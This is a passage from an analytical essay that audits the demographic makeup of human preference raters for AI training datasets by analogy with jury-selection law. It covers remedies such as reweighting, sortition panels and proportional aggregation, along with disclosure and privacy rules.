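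HUMAINE's results for British and American users suggest that older people are distinctive, but this may not hold in France. Community Alignment can help test this because at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor could compare agreement within and across age groups.

Meta is unusually open about the cause. People over 55 had serious trouble with the rating tool and needed help by live video call, and their work often came in late or incomplete. The rating page had two scrollbars, and the instructions included a warning about them. Meta also reports that its vendor could usually invite the right mix of people but had difficulty getting ratings from them, so the loss happened mainly after the invitation, as it did with women in Jackson County.

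Meta removed more than 350 people for poor work and did not publish their ages. Only about 270 raters across all five countries were 55 or older, so the removals could explain much of the shortfall in that age group or none of it.

The English requirement is easier to justify than an awkward tool, whose only justification is the cost of replacing it. Raters judged answers in their own language, but had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English so that the vendor could check the quality of their work. Meta paid professionals to translate 1,146 prompts, so it could have afforded to translate a page of instructions, but checking explanations written in Hindi or Portuguese would have cost more.

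Assuming that older people in France are a distinctive group, there is a prima facie case against the French pool, and the justification for the gap is weak. Meta tried to fix the problem with a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, and the balanced subset cut the gap by more than half.

In the same pool, women were 30.1% of the raters in India, while Meta was aiming for half. That is a disparity of 20 points, or 40% of the target. Meta mentions availability, engagement and task difficulty as general reasons, but gives no figures showing how much each contributed.

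The choice of benchmark matters as much here as it did for the voter list in *Duren*. In the US, people aged 55 and over were 12.2% of the full sample and 18.0% of the balanced subset. The subset was within 5 points of Meta's target for AI users. But 38% of US adults are 55 or older, so the subset underrepresents them by 20 points if it is meant to represent the public.

The US subset is even less representative on education. Only 9.4% of its members had no schooling beyond secondary school, compared with about 37% of Americans aged 25 and over. Meta had planned to balance education as well, but found it the hardest trait to match and left it out.

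### The results side by side

"No record" means that the published material doesn't allow the step.

| Step | InstructGPT | PRISM, full pool | PRISM, UK sample | HPSv3 | Community Alignment, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | US adults | The world's adults | Adults in England and Wales | None stated (US adults used here) | French users of generative AI |
| Group | 55 or older | Living in India | 65 or older | Over 40 | 55 or older |
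| Share of benchmark | 38% | 17% | 23.5% | 60% | 22–27% (inferred) |
| Share of pool | 5% of those who answered | 0% | 16.5% or more | 11% at most | 7.7% |
| Absolute disparity | 33 points (21 of 40 raters unknown) | 17 points | Up to 7 points | 49 points | 15–20 points |
| Comparative disparity | 86% (21 of 40 raters unknown) | 100% | Up to 30% | 82% | 65–72% |
| Rating-weighted share | No record | 0% | Can be counted from public data | No record | No figure by age |
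| Is the group distinctive? | Probably | No record | Probably | No record | Probably, and testable |
| Cause | No record | The vendor's workforce | Slow places go to other groups | No record | The rating tool; ages of removed raters unknown |
| Justification | Legal limits on hiring | Cost of a second vendor | Speed | Agreement with artists | Weak |
| Verdict | Unproven | Prima facie case if the group is distinctive | Borderline | Shortfall proven, cause unknown | Prima facie case if the group is distinctive |

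PRISM and Community Alignment received the worst verdicts partly because their makers published enough for an auditor to find fault. OpenAI and the HPSv3 researchers published too little for anyone to complete a case against their pools, which may be less representative.

### The records an audit needs

Most of the empty steps come from three kinds of missing record.

An auditor needs the number of people in each group at every selection stage. Kirk and colleagues kept such counts, so they could show that Prolific had few workers in Asia. Meta could say that its invitations were balanced but its ratings were not. With figures for each stage, an auditor could measure how many people each group lost between invitation and rating.

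Raters should report their own traits in categories that match the benchmark's. PRISM let people describe their ethnicity in their own words and received 264 different answers. When the researchers had a language model sort these answers, it classed some people who had written "American" as White, and two researchers had to check the results by hand. A list of census categories with a box for free text would avoid most of this work.

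Some countries have no suitable categories. France has little official data on ethnicity, so Meta sorted French raters into immigrants and non-immigrants. A person born in Lyon to Algerian parents counts as a non-immigrant, so a sample balanced on this trait could leave out French people of Algerian descent entirely.

Unanswered questions can affect the result as much as wrong categories. In Community Alignment's US sample, 7.4% of raters were Hispanic and 18.3% preferred not to state their ethnicity. The Hispanic share could therefore be anywhere from 7.4% to 25.7%, which could mean either a serious shortfall or a surplus. An auditor should report the whole range, as with the InstructGPT raters who did not respond.

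Calculating a rating-weighted share also requires a stable code for each rater and a count of that rater's ratings. Community Alignment keeps each person's ratings separate, and its figures suggest that no small group dominates. The median rater made 67 comparisons and the average was 65. The busiest rater had 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median of 26 but still a tiny part of the total.

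All of this fits in a table with one row per applicant and columns for the code, traits, last stage reached, reason for leaving and number of ratings. A vendor already needs most of these columns to pay people.

### How challengers see a court's records

Courts keep comparable records of jury selection. Under the 1968 federal jury statute, the parties in a case may inspect and copy these records while they prepare a challenge (28 U.S.C. 1867(f)), and the clerk must keep them for four years after the court empties the jury wheel.

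The U.S. Supreme Court read this right broadly in *Test v. United States* (1975), decided the same month as *Taylor*. A defendant facing drug charges claimed that the jury lists underrepresented Black people, students and people with Spanish surnames, and asked to see them. The trial court refused. The Supreme Court held that a litigant has essentially an unqualified right to inspect the lists, so the defendant didn't have to prove anything first. It reasoned that without inspection, a party would almost never be able to find out whether it had a good challenge.

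The statute covers only federal courts, and most criminal trials take place in state courts. In *No Records, No Right* (2016), Nina Chernoff argues that courts often defeat fair cross-section claims by denying defendants the records they need. Some judges ask for evidence that a group is underrepresented before they release the records that would show it. A defendant can meet that demand only by luck, for example by noticing who is sitting in the courtroom.

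An outside auditor of AI raters is in a weaker position than those defendants because the auditor has no judge to ask. With HPSv3, for instance, the auditor can see the shortfall but cannot demand the pass rates that might explain it. An audit rule modelled on *Test* would give a qualified auditor the counts for each stage on request, without first requiring proof of a shortfall.

### What developers disclose

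Early disclosures were small but specific. OpenAI surveyed 21 of its raters in 2020 and 19 in 2022, and told the 2020 group that their answers would not affect hiring or firing. Kirk and colleagues collected several surveys from this period. One covered the 28 people who supplied more than 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's early assistant, none of whom was 55 or older. Another covered 533 people in the UK who rated answers for a DeepMind chatbot, 12% of whom were 55 or older.

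Large developers' reports on their main models have since become less specific. In its report on Claude 4 (2025), Anthropic wrote that it hires raters through data platforms and expects those platforms to pay fairly and treat workers well. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 (2025) listed human trainers among its sources of data. Neither company reported the number of raters, their countries or their ages. Coyne found that technical reports often explain choices about raters only partly or not at all. Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include demographic details as full as PRISM's.

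Meta's Community Alignment is the main exception among large companies, but it is a research dataset released for others to use. Its raters may have little in common with the people who rate answers for Meta's commercial models, so an auditor should not treat either pool as evidence about the other.

### What transparency laws require

No major transparency law requires AI companies to report their raters' demographics. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but the official template concentrates on sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites and user data. A company can complete it without reporting how old its raters were or where they lived.

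The Act also requires technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can request. This must describe where the data came from, how the company obtained and selected it, and what methods the company used to detect bias. A regulator could reasonably ask about raters under those headings, but the Act doesn't list rater demographics among the required information, and the public has no right to see the documents.

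California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must describe the types of labels in any labelled data and state whether a dataset contains personal information, but it doesn't have to describe the people who supplied the labels. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but has no rule about who rates a model's answers.

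A developer can therefore comply with all of these laws and still leave every "No record" cell in the table empty. The laws don't forbid disclosure either, so a company could add a page on its raters to the summaries it already publishes.

### Collecting sensitive traits safely

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars a company from collecting or otherwise processing data about a person's ethnicity, religion, politics, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but its validity is doubtful when workers fear losing a contract if they refuse. Age and gender are not on the restricted list, so an auditor in Europe can more easily check whether a pool lacks older people than whether it lacks Muslims. The law still applies when names are replaced with codes, as long as someone holds the key that links the codes to the names.

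The risk of being identified is greatest in small groups. One PRISM participant lived in Iceland, where Prolific had only 11 eligible workers. Anyone who knew that person's country, age, gender and religion could probably guess their name, and could then read what they had told a chatbot about controversial subjects.

*GENDIS* (2026), a set of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had only three raters per country. The paper reports that each country had two women and one man, and describes the raters' languages and knowledge of local slang. It withholds the more sensitive traits because the panels were so small. A further table broken down by gender would have exposed the only man in each country.

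If a developer reports every count below ten as "fewer than ten", anyone auditing the published figures cannot tell a group with nine raters from a group with none. An independent auditor can solve this by reviewing the exact counts in confidence and publishing only whether the group fell below the limit.

Federal courts use a similar compromise for jurors. They ask about race on a questionnaire and explain that they use the answer only to prevent discrimination, not to decide whether the person qualifies. Challengers may inspect the records, but anyone who discloses them unlawfully can face a fine or up to a year in prison. A contract could bind the auditor of a rater pool in much the same way.

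The developer can also collect less personal data. If an auditor names the groups in advance, the developer needs only the traits that define them, and can use broad age bands where exact birth dates would identify people. The vendor can store the traits separately from the ratings, under separate codes, and join the two only to calculate totals. Raters should be able to decline any question without losing work, but the developer should report how many declined, because a high number can prevent an auditor from reaching any verdict.

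## Repairing a skewed pool and what it does to the model

A developer whose pool fails the audit can recruit more raters from the underrepresented group, give its existing members more weight, or train on a smaller panel that matches the population. Each repair changes whose preferences go into training, but how much the model changes also depends on how the developer handles disagreement among raters.

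### How courts repair a jury pool

A defendant who wins a fair cross-section claim can have the case heard by a properly drawn jury. In *Duren*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction and sent the case back to Missouri's courts. Under the federal jury statute, a judge who finds a substantial failure in how the court selected a trial jury must halt the case until the court has selected one properly. For a developer, the nearest equivalent is to discard the ratings and train again on new ones. This is expensive, and it won't correct the skew if the new raters come from the same recruitment process.

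The more lasting repair is a wider source list. The U.S. Code's *Juries; Trial by Jury* requires federal courts to use one where voter lists alone are not enough.

Some courts have instead removed names until the list's proportions matched the census. Georgia's courts called this "balancing the box", according to WABE's *Georgia's Jury Selection Process to Change July 1*. *Ricks v. The State* (2017), a Supreme Court of Georgia decision, explains that a census comes only once a decade, so the lists in fast-changing counties could be badly out of line by the end of the decade. Under a 2011 law, a state body now builds every county's list each year from voter and driver records, and each list should include at least 85% of the county's adults. At 85%, a group that makes up 20% of adults could still be only about 6% of the list, if everyone missing belonged to that group.

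Ricks won because Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had its software vendor rework the state's list by an outdated method. The county's jury clerk didn't know how the vendor's system worked, and nobody had given the vendor the current rule. A developer that orders a repair from a data vendor should therefore do its own check of the resulting pool.

A federal court in Michigan also removed names, and its figures show how wasteful this can be. In 1992, Black people were 4.2% of the population around Bay City but 3.45% of the 4,829 qualified jurors on the court's list. The court removed 877 people who were not Black, nearly one in five of them. Black jurors then made up 4.2% of the list, but there were still only 166 of them. Recruiting would have needed far fewer changes. If a group has m members in a pool of n people, the number it must add to reach a share p is

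**Members to add = (p × n − m) / (1 − p)**

For Bay City, this is (0.042 × 4,829 − 166) / 0.958, or about 38.4. Adding 39 Black jurors would therefore have raised the Black share of the pool about as much as 877 removals.

In *United States v. Ovalle* (1998), the Sixth Circuit rejected the plan and ordered a new trial because federal law forbids courts to exclude anyone from jury service on account of race. Developers may face similar limits, like the ones OpenAI cited when it hired InstructGPT's raters. Advertising the work more widely may avoid that problem, since nobody loses a place because of their race.

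### Reweighting a small pool

A developer can repair a skewed pool without recruiting new raters by counting some raters' choices more heavily than others'. A court can't do this with a jury because it has to give each juror one vote.

Suppose a pool has ten raters, two of them over 55, and people over 55 make up 40% of the benchmark population. A panel of five that matched the population would have two older raters and three younger ones. If the developer drew such panels by lot, both older raters would be on every panel, and each of the eight younger raters would have a 3/8 chance of selection. The developer can instead keep all ten raters and use these probabilities, 1 and 0.375, as their weights.

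Suppose the two older raters choose the shorter answer 90% and 50% of the time, an average of 70%. The younger raters choose it 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, an average of 40%.

| Method | Calculation | Overall preference for the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | (2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.4) / 10 | 46% |
| Weight by selection probability | (2 × 1 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.375 × 0.4) / 5 | 52% |
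| Use one panel of five | Depends on which three younger raters the lottery picks | 40% to 64% |

Reweighting turns a slight preference for long answers into a slight preference for short ones. The single panels also average 52% across all possible draws, but any one of them can be far from that average.

After reweighting, two people represent 40% of the population. If the one who chose the shorter answer 90% of the time has unusual tastes, reweighting gives those tastes more influence. Reweighting also reduces the effective number of raters from ten to eight. It can't help a group with no members in the pool, such as people living in India in PRISM's case, so raters from that group have to be recruited.

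### Training on a panel drawn by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery that must satisfy demographic quotas. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this on PRISM's raters, using US adults as the benchmark. They set quotas on seven traits and let each group's share of the panel be up to a tenth above or below its target, so a group that makes up half of US adults could hold between 45% and 55% of the places.

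Many different panels can satisfy such quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN decides how likely each one is to be drawn. It makes the lowest selection probability of any rater as high as it can, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Sana and colleagues used the resulting lottery in two ways:

- **Hard Panel** draws one panel of 145 people and trains only on their ratings.
- **Soft Panel** keeps the whole pool and weights each rater by the probability that the lottery would select them.

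Both schemes first average the training error over each person's pairs, so that someone who rated 60 pairs has no more influence than someone who rated 20. If L_i is that average for rater i, and π_i is the rater's selection probability, training tries to reduce

**Hard Panel error = sum of L_i over the panel / 145**

**Soft Panel error = sum of π_i × L_i over all raters / sum of π_i**

Sana and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on each version of the data. For comparison, they trained it on all of PRISM's pairs without weights, and on PRISM's census-matched US sample alone.

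The test used 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 US adults had helped write in an earlier project. Those adults were broadly representative of the country and had cast 38,252 votes on the proposed rules. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different order each time.

The Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model did so in 52.0%. Each model's score in the table below is the average number of the other four models it outranked. The training schedule gave every trained model the same number of steps, which determined the number of passes.

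| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average passes through the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

Two smaller Llama models finished in the same order. Sana and colleagues conclude that a demographically representative panel produces a model closer to the public's values.

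### Why the Hard Panel did so well

Representativeness can't be the whole explanation, because the Soft Panel uses the same lottery. Sana and colleagues prove that the Hard Panel error, averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, exactly equals the Soft Panel error. In the small example above, reweighting and the average panel likewise both gave 52%. The two schemes are therefore equally representative on average, but the Soft Panel's gain over the full pool was only about a seventh of the Hard Panel's.

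The proof is consistent with a gap between the two models, because a model trained on one panel can differ from one trained on the average of all panels. But something other than average representativeness must explain the gap.

One possible explanation is chance in who was selected. The study describes a single Hard Panel, and its 145 members may happen to share the tastes of the people who wrote the 75 principles. The published margin of error for the 61.8% figure, about 1.6 points either way, comes from resampling the questions, so it doesn't account for how the result might vary with a different panel.

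Repetition is another possible cause. The models with smaller datasets saw each pair more often, and ranking the models by score or by number of passes through the data gives the same order. Sana and colleagues worried that these models had changed more during training, so they retrained two of them for fewer steps until the changes were of similar size. The order of the scores stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. But even with fewer steps, the Hard Panel model went through its data about 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool, so repetition could still be a cause.

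Their suggested explanations are that the lottery gives people with rare combinations of traits a reasonable chance of selection and treats people with identical traits equally. These properties might help explain why the Hard Panel beat PRISM's US sample, but they can't explain why it beat the Soft Panel, whose weights have both.

The all-American sample finished second. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members belonged to PRISM's US group, and another 27 belonged to the UK group. The quotas made the panel resemble US adults in traits such as religion, but a British churchgoer may judge a chatbot differently from an American one.

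A better experiment would draw ten panels from the lottery and ten more of the same size at random, with no quotas, and train a model on each for the same number of steps. If the models trained on random panels also beat the model trained on the full pool, the quotas aren't responsible for the improvement. If scores vary widely among the models trained on quota panels, much of the first result was due to luck.

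The Soft Panel's small gain is cleaner evidence that representativeness helps, because that model and the full-pool model were trained on the same pairs equally often. But the Soft Panel also weighted raters equally, while the full-pool model apparently weighted pairs equally. GPT-5.2 also had a slight bias toward longer answers, choosing them 53.7% of the time. That bias alone could produce a 52.0% win rate if the Soft Panel model's answers were longer in about three-quarters of comparisons.

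A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, also tests different panel sizes and a second dataset, and describes the benefit as "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel gave the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where choosing a panel meant discarding a lot of better data. A developer has reason to prefer the Soft Panel's weighting, because it keeps all the ratings and doesn't depend on one draw.

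### Where the jury right stops

All these repairs change the pool, and in jury law the right to a cross-section also applies only to the pool. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. Illinois* (1990), Daniel Holland's venire had 30 people, two of them Black, and the prosecutor struck both. Holland, who was white, argued that this denied him a fair chance of a representative jury. The Court ruled against him 5–4.

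Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the fair cross-section rule exists to secure an impartial jury, not a representative one. Without it, he wrote, the state could "stack the deck" by filling the pool with people inclined to convict. Once the pool is fair, each side may strike the people it thinks favour the other, which removes the extremes on both sides. *Batson*'s separate ban on striking jurors by race still stood, but Holland had not brought that claim to the Court.

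Scalia's reasoning depends on a contest between two sides with similar powers. But once a developer has assembled its raters, it alone decides whether to keep every rating or only the majority's, and no opponent can counter that choice. An auditor therefore has good reason to go further than the Court did and examine how the developer combines the ratings.

### How training can erase a minority

Suppose 30% of both the pool and the population prefer long answers to a certain kind of question, and the rest prefer short ones. The pool is then perfectly representative on that preference.

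If three people judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the long answer wins about 22% of the time. With 11 people per pair, it wins about 8% of the time. Adding raters normally makes a survey more accurate, but here it removes more of the minority's preferences from the data.

Keeping every rating solves only part of the problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70–30 split gives the short answer a lead of about 0.85 points. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In theory, the best possible result of training on these scores is

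**New odds of the short answer = old odds × e^(lead / β)**

Sana and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often, the ideal trained model would write about 4,800 short answers for every long one. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal result. Real training stops short of that ratio but moves the model toward it. People who prefer long answers could almost never see one, even though they make up 30% of both the public and the raters.

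If people who prefer long answers were 30% of the public but only 10% of the raters, repairing the pool would make no practical difference to them, because the short answer would win either way. Repairing a pool matters most when opinion is closely divided. In the ten-person example, reweighting raised support for short answers from 46% to 52%. By the same formula, the share of short answers the model writes would rise from 17% to 69%.

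### An experiment on both the pool and the aggregation

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, varied who the raters were and, separately, how to combine their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each scored five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. A model without safety training had written the answers to prompts about gender. The researchers used the scores to train seven small and medium-sized models, then had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, score what those models wrote.

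Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White people's ratings scored 0.046 higher on it than models trained on Black people's. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings, so these differences are good evidence that the makeup of a pool affects the model.

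GPT-4o-mini's scores are weaker evidence about which model is better. Black raters had given the same answers higher marks for emotional awareness than White raters did, so the two groups may mean different things by the term. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard. A model that suited Black users well could have scored lower if that standard matched the White raters'.

The way of handling disagreement had a larger effect on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

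| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Part of this pattern comes from the amount of data. About three people scored each answer, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last method, which keeps only the answers they agreed on, would have left about 260 of 1,761 to train on.

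The amount of data can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, because both leave one rating per answer. If three people score an answer 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority score is 1, and the third person's rating has no effect. The average is 2.3, which rounds to 2, so the third rating raises the score. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety, and the comparison supports that conclusion.

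But a less toxic model isn't necessarily more representative. The experiment measured how far toxicity fell, not whether the people who had been outvoted liked the result. To find that out, someone would have to show the finished models to members of each group.

### Giving a minority its share

In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, an early alternative to majority voting in which a developer decides who should sit on a simulated jury and software predicts how its members would vote. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the software predicts each rater's score from the text, a learned numerical profile of the rater and another of the rater's demographic groups.

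A developer judging insults aimed at women could then seat eight women and four men, even if most of the original raters were men. This controls the makeup of the jury itself, which the Court declined to do in *Holland*. But the jurors are only predictions, so if the pool had three deaf raters, a simulated jury with six deaf members would repeat what the software had learned from those three. And if the developer takes the majority verdict, a minority of jurors can still lose every time.

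Newer methods try to give each view a share of the model's answers that matches its share of the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes using only the comparisons to estimate how opinion could be divided among raters, then building a model whose behaviour is proportional to that division. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models. For any pair of answers, the fraction of reward models that score the first higher should equal the fraction of raters who prefer it. If 30% of raters prefer the longer answer, 30% of the reward models should score it higher. Each reward model then produces its own version of the chatbot.

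Neither method requires knowing which group a rater belongs to. That protects raters' privacy, but an auditor would still need to know their traits to check whether a particular group had received its share.

Repairing the pool matters more under proportional methods. Under majority rule, a group with 30% of the population can lose whether it supplies 30% of the ratings or 10%. Under a proportional rule, cutting its share of the ratings from 30% to 10% cuts its share of the answers by two-thirds.

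For some questions, a model should not give answers in proportion to how many raters prefer them. If 30% of raters choose the wrong dose of a medicine, the model should not recommend that dose 30% of the time. Proportional answers suit matters of taste, such as length or tone, much better, because a user who gets the less popular answer comes to no harm. They would still often give people a style they dislike, so it would be better to let users choose, for example between a short and a long version.

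### Tired or distressed raters

Working conditions could skew the ratings even if the pool matches the population exactly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If many raters share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging more of their ratings wouldn't remove the shift.

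In one of their illustrations, stress affects 20% of ratings and makes the raters who give them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Overall support for that answer rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points, so an even split becomes 53–47. Under the formula above, with β at 0.1, a model trained on that split would give the comforting answer about 77% of the time.

This hypothesis is untested, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it applies to preference raters. They rely mainly on reports of strain among content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts. Their figures of 20% and 15 points are only examples. They predict that a rater's taste for comforting answers will grow with exposure to distressing material, but only a company with records of each person's work could check. A vendor could run a stronger test by giving a random half of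 its raters shorter shifts and fewer upsetting conversations, then asking all its raters to judge the same pairs of answers.
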